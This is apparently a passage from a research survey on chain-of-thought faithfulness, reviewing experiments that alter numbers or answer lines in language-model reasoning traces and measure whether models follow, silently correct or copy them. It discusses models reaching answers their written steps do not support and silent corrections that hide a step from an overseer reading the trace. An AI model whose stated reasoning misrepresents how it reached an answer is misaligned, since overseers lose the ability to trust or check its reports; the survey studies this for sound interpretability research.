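In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) found that when a model added three-digit numbers, simple probes could read the correct sum from its internal vectors even if it wrote a wrong one. They also trained detectors that predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the written answer was right. Probes trained on plain addition worked well on traces for word problems that needed only addition. So the correct value can be present in the network when the written one is wrong, although the probes don't show that the model uses it.

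A model can recompute a changed number only if the step is easy enough. This fits Jia and Mu's finding that a changed number propagates much more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. It also explains how GPT-4 could recover on problems it couldn't solve without a reasoning trace. It only had to redo one multiplication or subtraction at a time, and it could still write out the rest of the solution.

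Recomputation can't explain the 100% figure for the two altered copies of 511, because adding 400 to 111 is no harder when the wrong result appears twice. Something has to prompt the model to rely on its own calculation instead of the written number.

### Recovering with and without saying so

Yee and colleagues varied how noticeable an error was by adding either 1 or 101 to a number. They sorted the recoveries by hand. In what they call a faithful recovery, the model points out the error, redoes the calculation, or writes the correct value directly after the wrong one. In an unfaithful recovery, it reaches the right answer, but the text doesn't make clear how. Faithful recovery is broader than self-correction because it includes repairs the model makes without comment. The table lists faithful recoveries as visible and unfaithful ones as silent.

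| Model, on GSM8K | Add 1: visible | Add 1: silent | Add 101: visible | Add 101: silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.7% | 28.4% | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.7% | 65.0% | 1.8% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.6% | 29.2% | 7.0% | 72.3% |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error. GPT-4 usually acknowledged the error when it recovered, while Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 returned to the right answer without mentioning it.

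In another experiment, Yee and colleagues kept the wrong number but replaced ten letters or other non-numerical characters in the text before it with random ones. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate rose from 69.5% to 98.6%, and only 1.4% of its responses showed the repair. This is some of the clearest evidence for discounting, because garbled letters don't supply the right value or make the arithmetic easier. They are a sign that the text may be unreliable, and Claude apparently gave the numbers in it less weight as a result.

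Asking the models to be careful to notice and fix mistakes raised Claude's rate of visible recovery on GSM8K from 3.2% to 15.9% and GPT-4's from 51.8% to 65.2%. Silent recoveries fell in both models.

Yee and colleagues conclude that visible and silent recovery come from distinct mechanisms, because the two respond differently to the same change. That difference could also have a simpler explanation. A model might detect errors in one way and have a separate tendency to comment on them, which varies with its training and instructions. They also state that whatever increased one kind of recovery decreased the other, but in their figures for Llama 3, both rise with the size of the error.

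A newer test design might help distinguish between these accounts. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) places an error such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of a model's reasoning, then checks the reasoning and the final answer separately to look for what it calls hidden self-correction.

Models trained to reason at length are better at finding errors than the models of 2024. In a test reported by von Recum and colleagues, a model must find the first wrong step in someone else's solution. On multistep arithmetic, GPT-4 found it 44% of the time and OpenAI's o3 91%. Several open reasoning models also reached about 90%.

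The researchers also counted expressions of doubt, such as "wait", in the sentences after each edit. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped immediately after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in traces that ended in the right answer. When the researchers reworded a trace without changing its content, however, doubt fell to about half its normal level. Rewording also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit.

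In one case, the researchers inserted a correct step that another model had written. The reasoning model still responded with "Wait", then checked the step and confirmed that it was correct. So models may react to an altered trace partly because the text is unfamiliar.

### How a network might detect a wrong number

A model can detect an error by recomputing the result or by comparing numbers in the text. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found that four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters mainly compare numbers. They gave the models short solutions to judge as valid or invalid. One solution stated that 5 + 8 = 16 and then that Jane has 13 apples. The models could often spot the error, and the researchers traced this to "consistency heads", attention heads that respond to whether the digits of the two numbers match.

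When the solution contained the same error twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16" and "Jane had 16 apples", the numbers matched and the models did poorly. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right only 12% of the time, although every model could complete 5 + 8 correctly when asked.

The order of the layers seems to explain why a changed number often has no effect. The models compared the numbers in their middle layers, but the correct sum became readable only in higher layers, too late for the comparison to use it. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added the vector from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B to layer 1 at the next digit, the model detected most of the repeated errors.

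This would explain why GPT-OSS-20B followed the 611 whenever both copies agreed. But Kang and colleagues didn't look for consistency heads, and GPT-OSS is a larger model trained to reason, so the similarity only suggests that the same mechanism is involved.

### What GPT-OSS did with altered sums

Across five steps of the addition, GPT-OSS-20B followed a changed number 39.3% of the time on average. In one of these steps, the model only has to copy the 546 from "541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is". When the researchers changed the 546, the model copied the new number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original sum.

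Kang and colleagues conclude that at least half the time the model had already determined its answer independently of the trace. The result doesn't support a claim that strong, because the altered number is wrong by hundreds and comes right after "541 + 5", so the model could have computed the right sum from that part of the trace. The model also often gave substantial probability to both the altered and the original number. Counting only the more likely one classifies a step as either used or unused, when the model may have partly used it.

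In the next test, the model wrote freely after a number was changed. Two people labelled 60 of the continuations, which came from only five different additions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072.

| Continuation | Example | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: the model points out the error | "112 + 100 = 812? Wait" | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through: it carries the error to the end | 352 + 70 = 822, 822 + 5 = 827 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
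| Recovery: it adds a step that cancels the error | 252 + 175 = 252 + 500 − 325 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: it states the right sum after lines that lead to another | 598 + 3 = 601, so the sum is 901? | 13.3% | 6.0% |

Correction corresponds to self-correction, and follow-through to propagation. Override and recovery are closer to bypass, and Kang and colleagues treat them as signs that the model was justifying an answer it already had. The override is the more convincing sign. When adding 148 and 753, the model wrote the correct answer, 901, even though every line before it led to 601, and it started to recalculate only afterwards. The recovery example is less convincing because 500 − 325 is 175, so the line is an odd but valid way to continue from an unwanted 500.

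### Freezing the attention

The paper's most important experiment tests whether the model uses an altered number differently from an ordinary one. The researchers ran the model on 20 other, error-free additions and recorded the attention weights, which set how much each position contributes. Then they changed the second 511 in the test problems and forced the model to use the recorded weights, so that it attended to the altered number as it would to a correct one.

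| Attention weights | Next sum follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| The model sets them itself | 21.1% |
| Recorded from traces with an altered number | 14.7% |
| Recorded from traces without errors | 73.3% |

The middle row is a control. Forcing the weights made the model follow the altered number only when those weights came from undisturbed traces. When the model sets its own weights, it apparently shifts them away from a number that doesn't fit.

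A corruption test can therefore understate how much the model normally depends on a written number. Suppose the model normally takes most of its information about the next sum from the 511. The experimenter changes it to 611, the network detects the conflict with the first 511, and attention moves to other sources. The next sum stays at 541. The experimenter concludes that the model doesn't normally use the 511, when in fact the edit caused the model to stop using it.

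Another test supports the same conclusion. Kang and colleagues left the text unchanged and replaced the number's vector in one layer at a time. Changes between about layers 5 and 19 mostly altered the next sum. Changes in earlier layers mostly did not, which suggests that the first few layers check the number. The model tends to use an error that is introduced after this check.

The 73.3% shouldn't be read as the true level of dependence, because a network with borrowed attention weights isn't in its normal state either. The result also comes from one step of an easy task. Undisturbed weights generally increased dependence at other steps, but both sets of recorded weights reduced it at the step that copies the final sum. With other instructions, and in a small DeepSeek model, most steps showed either almost complete dependence or almost none.

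It is unclear how the network marks a number as doubtful. Other researchers had linked a direction in the model's vectors to backtracking. When Kang and colleagues subtracted that direction at the altered number, the model followed the number 56.6% of the time instead of 21.1%. But the vectors of altered numbers hardly differed from ordinary ones along that direction, and Kang and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

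Zhao and colleagues found a comparable direction by subtracting the average vector of low-scoring sentences from that of high-scoring ones. Adding it to a sentence nearly tripled the attention the sentence received. They also added it to altered sentences that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model had ignored. At the most effective layer, 55% of the model's correct answers became wrong, compared with 4% when they added a random vector of the same size. They counted any wrong answer, so the model may not always have followed the altered number. Still, an internal signal that researchers can adjust seems to partly control whether a model uses a sentence.

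In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) recommend using replacement sentences that the model itself generated. They have the model generate many continuations from the same point and select one with the content they want. In their tests on decisions, these sentences had larger and more consistent effects than handwritten ones, which the model often ignored or soon overwrote. They also found that models tend to restate an important idea later if an experimenter removes it. Applying their method to the pen-shop problem would mean collecting cases where the model itself miscalculates 14 × 6. That would be a fairer test, but a strong model would hardly ever make that mistake.

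### Should a model follow a wrong number?

A model's failure to follow a changed number doesn't by itself show that its trace is unfaithful, because a careful reader should correct a number that contradicts the question. A person who reads "17 × 6" in a solution about 14 boxes will assume that someone made a slip and carry on with 14, while still using the rest of the written solution.

A model is more likely to correct a changed number when doing so takes little computation. Copying a 14 from the question takes almost none, redoing 14 × 6 takes some, and replacing a result that took forty lines to reach takes a great deal. If a model ignores an error that is easy to repair, that is little evidence about whether it normally uses such numbers. If it ignored a change to the forty-line result without redoing the work, it would be much harder to believe that the trace reflects how the model reached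 its answer.

The same argument is also a reason not to treat carrying a changed number forward as a virtue. Arithmetic errors lowered accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points across the 13 models that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested. A model that used every written number without checking it would appear fully dependent on its trace in a corruption experiment, but it would be worse at arithmetic.

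If one accepts this, several of the results are much weaker evidence. GPT-4's 68% and 65% are what one would expect from a model that reads word problems well, because the steps in those problems are easy to redo. The copying step in GPT-OSS is no stronger as evidence, because the model could get the right sum with one easy addition. Part of the True-Thinking Score is open to the same objection, since it also relies on false numbers. The objection doesn't apply to the shorter traces that Zhao and colleagues obtained by training, because nobody put an error in them. Those traces show that a model can do without many of its sentences, though the sentences it can do without may still be accurate.

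The reply accounts less well for silent recoveries, in which the model corrects a number without saying so. It explains why a model returns to 202 after an 87, but not why the trace omits the correction. A person may correct a misprint without comment while reading, but someone writing out a calculation would normally have to show where the right number came from. When GPT-OSS arrives at 601 and then writes 901, or Claude 3 Opus reaches the right answer with no visible correction, the text is missing a step that affected the result. An overseer who checked only the written arithmetic would find that it doesn't lead to the answer.

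Even so, these are altered traces, and the originals may have been complete. Evidence that doesn't require a false number in the trace avoids this objection. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards to a cosine of 0.8, the researchers had changed only the answer the user suggested, so the model had no written mistake to correct.

A model's own mistakes would be another source of such evidence. Yee and colleagues examined 74 flawed traces that GPT-4 had written without interference, and in 7 of them it made a calculation error and carried it forward. So models sometimes follow their own wrong numbers, but the paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 made a similar error and corrected it.

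## How the final answer is read off the trace

Even if a model calculates every number in its trace, it still has to turn the finished trace into an answer. Suppose an experimenter changes only the closing line of the pen-shop trace, so that it reads "14 × 6 = 84. 84 × 3 = 252. 252 − 50 = 202. The answer is 212."

A model that replies 202 has used the calculation or worked the problem out again, while one that replies 212 has taken its answer from the last line. Even a model that replies 212 might use its own steps when it writes a trace, calculating each number from the one before, then writing the result on the answer line and copying it from there.

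### Three small models and the last number

*The Readout Shortcut*, by Ming Liu, isolates this last stage in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Liu used the first 500 test problems in GSM8K and kept the ones each model could solve. In the main experiments, Liu placed a human-written solution in the model's turn, followed by "####", the marker that comes before the answer in GSM8K, so the model had to give the answer immediately.

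Liu altered numbers by moving them up or down by 30%, or by 1 if they were very small. If every number except the answer changes, the pen-shop trace might become "18 × 5 = 109. 109 × 4 = 177. 177 − 65 = 202." The models' accuracy was as follows:

| Numbers in the trace | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| All altered except the answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
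| All altered | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |

Nonsense that ended in the right number worked about as well as a correct solution. Including the answer raised accuracy by 92 percentage points in Qwen, 88 in Llama and 54 in Gemma, while making all the other numbers correct added at most 2.4 points. Gemma's results are less certain. Liu attributes its 60.4% to a clash between the test format and Gemma's chat format, but an appendix gives 99.7% for what seems to be the same condition.

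When the models wrote their own traces without interference, their final answers matched the last number in the trace 96% to 97% of the time. Wrong answers matched it 91% to 96% of the time. The altered traces are much better evidence of copying than these matches, which would be expected even if the models calculated their answers, because a model that calculates a wrong result will usually write it last and then repeat it. Liu takes the matches as further evidence of copying, arguing that a model that really calculated its answer would make errors that match other numbers too.

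### A wrong number can be worse than none

The models might copy the last number because they can't use the trace in any other way. To test this, Liu kept the steps correct and changed only what came at the end. One version replaced every copy of the answer with a wrong number, as in "252 − 50 = 212." Another cut the trace off before the answer first appeared (after "84 × 3 = 252" in the pen-shop example).

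| Trace before the "####" | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Correct steps, wrong number in place of the answer | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| The same, plus "The answer is determined by the steps above." | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |

When the trace stated a wrong answer, Qwen and Llama repeated it more than 90% of the time, and Gemma 57% of the time. Removing that answer raised accuracy by 32 points in Qwen, 10 in Llama and 5 in Gemma. The models could therefore use the correct steps to some extent, but did so only when there was no stated answer to copy. In about three quarters of the problems, one operation on numbers in the last remaining sentence would give the answer. Qwen solved 45% of those problems and 23% of the rest.

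Liu doesn't claim to know whether the network suppresses its own calculation or never starts one. Copying is also reasonable here, because the number after "####" in a solution with this format normally repeats the result just reached. And Qwen, which gained most when the wrong number was removed, still failed on 60% of problems when it had to finish the calculation itself.

### The wording around the number

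In the experiment with the 87% to 95% copying rates, the trace still contained the right answer, followed by a false one in a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is 45." Qwen and Llama copied the false number about 95% of the time when it differed from the right one by 1, and about 88% of the time when it was a random number with the same number of digits.

The position of the number explains only part of this. Liu kept the false number in the same place and changed the words around it:

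| How the false number appeared | Qwen copied it | Llama copied it |
|---|---|---|
| "Therefore, the answer is X." | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| "But wait, actually it should be X" | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| The number alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note: X" | 20.6% | 33.9% |

The models mostly copied a number when the text presented it as an answer. If the number stood alone or appeared in a note, they usually gave the correct answer from the previous line instead. The choice of marker mattered little, since copying stayed above 90% when Liu replaced "####" with invented markers such as "##FINAL##".

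The models also differed in which false answers they copied. When the false answer was a subtotal from earlier in the trace, like the 84 in the pen-shop example, Qwen copied it 86% of the time. Llama copied it 25% of the time and otherwise nearly always gave the right answer. Llama's readout seems to depend partly on the role a number has already played in the calculation.

### Which attention heads carry the answer

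If a model copies its answer from the trace, some attention heads must bring the number to the final position. Liu ranked the heads in each model by how strongly they attend from the end of the trace to the right answer, then set the output of the top ones to zero.

In Llama, switching off five heads lowered accuracy from 99% to 79%, while switching off random sets of five had no effect. Most of the resulting errors were two or three times the right answer. Liu interprets these as the model trying to calculate the answer, and failing, because it could no longer copy. In Qwen, switching off the top five heads made no difference, but switching off 20 lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 22%. In Gemma, switching off a single head in layer 14 lowered accuracy by 19 points.

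These results support copying through attention, but they don't show which heads are responsible. A head whose output is exactly zero puts the network in an unusual state, so Liu repeated the experiment with each head's average output instead. The loss from the single Gemma head was then only 0.5 points, and the largest loss in Llama was 6.5 points. Qwen still lost 34 points and Gemma 52 when 20 heads were switched off. Readout in those two models probably depends on many heads that can partly replace one another.

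### The answer line in corruption experiments

This copying can mislead researchers who alter finished traces to find out which steps matter. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, demonstrated the problem on GSM8K solutions that end with "The answer is X." Garcia divided each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by swapping operators, adding 1 to numbers or exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". A second set of traces had a placeholder sentence in place of the answer line. Qwen 2.5-3B scored as follows:

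| Part corrupted | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

The last third of the trace contains the answer line, and corrupting that line changes the number the model copies. Without that line, the loss from corrupting the last third fell from 76 points to 4, and the middle third became the most sensitive part. The first column is therefore not good evidence that the model does its important reasoning at the end.

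The direction of the result is clear, but the ratio of 19 is imprecise. The confidence interval for the smaller loss runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points, so the true ratio could be from about 11 to 95. Some of the corrupted lines may also have kept the answer. For example, swapping the operator in "252 − 50 = 202" gives "252 + 50 = 202", and the model can still copy the 202. This would help explain how a 3-billion-parameter model stayed at 92%.

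The same pattern appeared on competition mathematics. Corrupting the last third of the trace lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 69% to 6% when the traces ended in a boxed answer, and from 54% to 51% when they didn't.

Garcia also varied the steps and the answer line independently. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
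|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | False | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | False | 2% | 4.7% |

When the answer line was correct, accuracy was near 100% even if the steps were wrong. When the answer line was false, correct steps recovered only part of the lost accuracy, raising Qwen 2.5-3B's from 2% to 40%. The steps therefore have some influence at readout, but it would be hard to see with a correct answer line because accuracy is already so high.

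Adding an answer line to traces without one had the opposite effect to removing an existing line. On 60 artificial problems whose solutions don't state the result, adding a correct line raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 17% to 57%. When the added line was false, the model gave the false answer 62% of the time and never gave the correct one.

Garcia considered whether models might follow a false final answer only in solutions they hadn't written. When Qwen 2.5-3B was given 147 of its own correct traces, each with a false answer line added, it followed the false line 69% of the time. The rate for traces it hadn't written was 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. The behaviour isn't specific to numbers either, since the same model followed a false final answer 76% of the time on 150 common-sense questions with answers in words.

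### Larger models

In Garcia's experiments, models with 3 to 8 billion parameters followed false answer lines about half the time or more, and the largest model almost never did. Where a model's two percentages add up to less than 100, the remainder is other answers.

| Model | Followed the false line | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 28% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 47% | 0% |
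| Qwen 2.5-7B | 59% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 27% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

Not all of these rows are comparable, because Garcia used two versions of the test and the false ending was stronger in one of them. The three larger Qwen 2.5 models are the most comparable, because they all received the same 100 problems in the milder version. Their rates were 59%, 6% and 1%.

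Model size can't be the only reason some models follow the false line more often than others. With the stronger ending, Qwen3-14B followed it 48% of the time and Qwen 2.5-14B 17.5%. The DeepSeek model, which has as many parameters as Qwen 2.5-7B, still followed the false line despite being trained on reasoning traces. Training to follow instructions doesn't seem to cause this either, since Qwen 2.5-7B followed the false line 90% of the time before that training and 59% after.

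Even when Garcia excluded the 30% of problems that Qwen 2.5-32B could solve from the question alone, the model followed the false line in only 1.4% of cases. Its ability to solve those problems without the trace therefore doesn't seem to explain why it rarely followed the false lines. It also solved every problem when the trace had no answer line, and corrupting any third of those traces lowered its accuracy by at most 2 points.

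Qwen 2.5-14B falls in between. It rarely followed a false line placed after correct steps, but corrupting the last third of its traces lowered its score by 17 points when the traces had an answer line and by 2 points when they didn't. The location of the answer can therefore distort a corruption experiment even if the model rarely follows false answers.

### Why the two studies disagree about Qwen 2.5-7B

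Liu also tested two larger models, which copied the false number less often. Qwen2.5-7B copied it 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 32% of the time, depending on the number. Both still relied heavily on the right answer being in the trace. When the other numbers in the trace were wrong, removing the answer as well lowered Qwen's score by 94 points and Llama's by 80. So the larger models still took their answers from the trace, but were more selective about which number they took.

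Garcia tested the same Qwen model and found that it followed the false line 59% of the time in the milder version and 100% in the stronger one. Both studies are large enough that chance can't explain the gap between 9.5% and 59%, so differences between the prompts probably caused it.

In Liu's experiment, the right answer is still visible because the false sentence comes after the step that contains it. The pen-shop trace, for example, would end "252 − 50 = 202. Therefore, the answer is 212." Garcia's false line replaces the true answer line, so no line gives 202 as the final answer. But Garcia left the steps above it unchanged, and the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer. The right answer is probably still visible there in many of Garcia's traces too.

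The effect of removing the right answer from the trace varied among Liu's small models. Qwen2.5-1.5B copied the false number about 90% of the time whether or not the right answer remained. Gemma copied it 12% to 19% of the time when the right answer remained and 57% when it was gone, though the lower figures come only from problems where Gemma handled the test format properly. A selective model may reject a false number only when the trace contains a better candidate. Qwen2.5-7B was selective in Liu's test, so it might also follow false answers much more often when the right one is missing or harder to find. Liu ran the version without the right answer only on the three small models.

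The prompts also differ in other ways. Liu put the trace in the model's own turn, ended it with "####" and, in this experiment, shuffled the steps before the answer. Garcia's paper doesn't print the full prompt, but the jump from 59% to 100% between its two versions shows how strongly the format affects this model. In the version that reached 100%, the model often put a minus sign in front of its answer, even when the trace contained no false line. Garcia ignored these signs when scoring. With exact matching, the 100% drops to 30%, but the share of right answers is zero under either rule.

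In both studies, larger models were less likely to follow false closing answers. Neither study establishes the size at which this happens, and there may be no single size, since the prompt makes such a large difference.

### Wrong final numbers in reasoning models

A model trained to reason at length has more opportunity to check a stated result before it answers. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) gave five such models a problem and a reasoning trace with changed digits in its stated results. A line introduced the trace as the model's "previous thought", and the model then reasoned again before answering. The experiment therefore tests whether the model trusts an earlier result, as well as how it reads the final answer off the trace.

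One problem was 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, which is 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed one digit, which made the stated product too large by a million. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the multiplication again and reached the last addition with every partial sum correct:

$$159{,}973{,}350{,}017{,}180 + 38{,}697{,}082$$

The model redid nearly all of the calculation, but it still wrote the false product from the altered trace as the sum.

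On word problems with one changed digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao always adopted the false result, OpenAI's o1 did so about a third of the time, and o3-mini never did. These rates come from only six problems, and DeepSeek-R1 seems to have answered just three of them. It stopped without answering the others.

Kimi and Doubao still adopted the false result when the prompt stated that the earlier thinking was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 avoided it fully only when Cui and colleagues forced its reply to begin with a statement that its earlier thinking was wrong. Models detected errors more often when more digits had changed. In one response, a model found that its total differed from the earlier one by $3,000 and corrected it.

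All five models are old, and the false numbers were very hard to spot, with only one wrong digit in as many as fifteen. The results show that a model can follow a stated result rather than its own correct steps, even when it has room to reason, but they don't show how often current models do this.

Models don't always adopt a stated answer, though, even when it is right. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025), researchers inserted a correct solution, including the answer, into the unfinished reasoning of four models as if the models had written it. The models often ignored it, and in one example the model almost always reached a wrong answer. An answer in the middle of a trace may have much less influence than one at the end.

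The final answer can also come from outside the trace. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studied cases in which a user pressed Qwen3-32B to change its answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model reached the right letter in its trace but then gave a wrong one. In 84% of these cases, the right letter was still the most probable answer immediately after the trace. The researchers attribute the switch to competition in the network's later layers between the trace's conclusion and the letter the user had suggested.

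### How early the answer is available

If small models copy a stated answer at the end, they might also have determined that answer at the start and written steps that didn't affect it. To test this, Garcia had two Qwen models write traces for 200 problems, stopped them after each step and asked for the answer immediately.

| Stopped after | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.5% | 1.5% |
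| Step 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Step 2 | 14% | 8% |
| Step 3 | 27% | 14% |
| The whole trace | 56% | 49% |

After the first step, the models could answer only 3.5% and 4.1% of the problems they eventually solved. When Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B increasingly long openings of a correct solution, its accuracy also rose, from 5% after one step to 53% after three and 99% with the complete solution. For these models and problems, the answer evidently becomes available only as the steps accumulate. This fits Kudo and colleagues' finding that probes could first read intermediate values shortly before the model wrote them.

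The measure counts only right answers, so the 3.5% leaves out cases where a model settled early on a wrong answer and wrote steps to fit it. The result also can't be extended to much stronger models, which can solve many such problems without any trace.

For the small models, the two kinds of experiment together suggest that written steps matter while the model is working towards a result and much less once it has stated one. If such a model wrote 87 instead of 84 and carried the error through to 211, the answer line would contain 211 and the model would copy it, so the 87 would affect the final answer through the later lines.

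### What this means for older corruption studies

Garcia proposes three controls for experiments of this kind:

- Ask the question without the trace. If the model does about as well, it may be ignoring the trace altogether, and its resistance to altered steps reveals nothing about which steps matter.
- Record where the trace states the final answer, and repeat the experiment with that statement removed. If the most sensitive part of the trace moves, the original result reflected the location of the answer.
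- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. An experimenter who alters only the end can't distinguish a step the model needs from an answer it copies.

Garcia argues that the lack of such controls may have affected published conclusions, and treats the results for Qwen 2.5-3B as a rerun of the test by Lanham and colleagues. In these results, the last steps seem the most important only when the answer line is present. But in the original test, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake and had the model write the rest of the trace again, so no original answer line remained for the model to copy. Gao, Yee and colleagues, and Jia and Mu also had the model continue from the altered number, so their results don't have this weakness, though they may have others.

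The controls matter most for experiments that alter or delete part of a finished trace but keep its ending. They also matter for methods that grade individual steps by their effect on the final answer, because these methods could give most of the credit to a step that just restates the answer.

Some recent studies already try to keep the model from reading a stated answer off the trace. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) measures whether a subset of steps is enough to produce the answer, and treats any step that contains a boxed answer as a shortcut to eliminate. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) cuts each trace before the model states or comments on its answer. It then uses GPT-5 to make small edits so that the trace implies the opposite answer without stating it, which gives the model being tested a chance to recover.

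Removing the answer line doesn't always remove the answer, because the calculation above it may contain the same number. For example, a pen-shop trace without "The answer is 202" still ends in "252 − 50 = 202". Liu's method avoids this by cutting the trace before the answer first appears.

The text that replaces the answer line can itself cause errors. When Garcia replaced the line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5-7B gave 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign. A more neutral sentence reduced the problem, but accuracy before any corruption still fell from 61% to 27%. Garcia therefore separately analyzed the 76 problems that the model solved with both endings. On those, corrupting the last third of the trace lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 points without it. This comparison is fairer, but it leaves out the 121 problems that the model solved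 only when the trace stated the answer.

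## Whether the order and position of numbers matter

A number's position can mean three things. Each digit has a place within the number, which the tokenizer can obscure. The number also has a place in the trace, such as near the beginning or close to the answer. Some numbers also indicate a position, such as the 3 in "Step 3", the 12 that labels the twelfth item of a list, or a pair of grid coordinates.

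*The Readout Shortcut* found that small models often copy the last number in a trace, so position matters at least at the very end. The order of everything before that number may matter less. Someone could rearrange the pen-shop trace as "252 − 50 = 202. 14 × 6 = 84. The answer is 202. 84 × 3 = 252." This version would contain the same information, and a reader could still find the answer.

### Shuffling a finished trace

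In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on OLMo-3.1 (32 billion parameters), GPT-OSS (120 billion) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion). Each model wrote ten traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The researchers rearranged each trace, returned it to the model that wrote it, and added "Thus, the answer is" so that the model had to answer immediately. When DeepSeek was given no trace, it solved none of the problems with those words added, but 46% without them, because it could reason from scratch.

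| Trace | OLMo | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| Lines in random order | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| Words in random order | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% |
| Tokens in random order | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| No trace | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |

Shuffling the lines barely reduced accuracy, and two of the three models did equally well with all the words shuffled. Only shuffling the tokens destroyed accuracy. The version of OLMo without instruction training scored 78.7% with shuffled lines, so the tolerance for shuffled lines doesn't come from that training.

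One trace that Chen and colleagues print suggests why line order matters so little. The problem asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The trace reaches the bases 21 and 49, adds them to get 70, and then repeats 70 six times, in lines such as "Thus answer 70." Shuffling the lines leaves all seven statements of the answer intact, so the model can find it in any of them without following the solution.

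Token shuffling is harder to explain this way. GPT-OSS has a single token for any number up to 999, so the 70 stays intact. But shuffling separates it from the words that mark it as the answer, and it may end up next to other digits, so that 70 and 56 become 7056.

In a control experiment, the researchers replaced every word with one drawn at random according to the trace's word frequencies, and accuracy fell to between 0% and 3.3%. This also complicates the explanation, because such a text should still contain the answer several times if each draw came from the same trace. The paper doesn't explain why accuracy was so much lower than with a shuffled trace.

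Line order mattered more on programming problems. Shuffling the lines of the reasoning trace lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points for OLMo, 6.9 for GPT-OSS and 2.5 for DeepSeek, although the paper's summary puts the loss below half a point for all models and subjects. Shuffling the words lowered OLMo's accuracy on these problems from 55.9% to 0.2%. A program is long and its lines must be in the right order, so the model can't copy it from one place in the trace as it can copy a number such as 70.

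### Hiding the digits and hiding the answer

Chen and colleagues also replaced parts of GPT-OSS's AIME traces with a block symbol. Accuracy rose from 91.3% to 96.0% when they masked every letter, and fell to 0% when they masked every digit. They conclude that the numbers are indispensable and the prose is redundant.

Masking every digit also hides the answer, so the 0% doesn't show that the model used its intermediate values. The model would fail completely whether it only copied the 70 or worked through every step. The score is lower than the 4% for no trace, perhaps because the model copied the block symbols.

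It is more informative to mask only the answer, wherever it appears in the trace. The researchers did this with the lines in order and shuffled, and with and without the question:

| What they masked | Question, lines in order | Question, lines shuffled | No question, lines in order | No question, lines shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 90.9% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Letters | 96.0% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 54.0% |
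| Answer | 73.3% | 71.3% | 63.7% | 65.7% |
| Letters and answer | 68.1% | 51.8% | 18.8% | 3.6% |
| Digits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masking the answer lowered the model's score by 18 points, to 73.3%, so the model relied on the stated answer in a substantial minority of cases. It scored only 4% without a trace, so the rest of the trace must have helped it reconstruct the answer.

It is unclear how much of the trace the model used. In the example, masking the 70 leaves "21+49 = ■", which the model can fill in with one addition. Similarly, small models could sometimes finish a solution when Liu cut it off before the answer. The masking result is good evidence that the model can use the numbers just before the answer, but it gives little evidence of whether the model uses numbers from earlier steps, like the 84 in the pen-shop trace.

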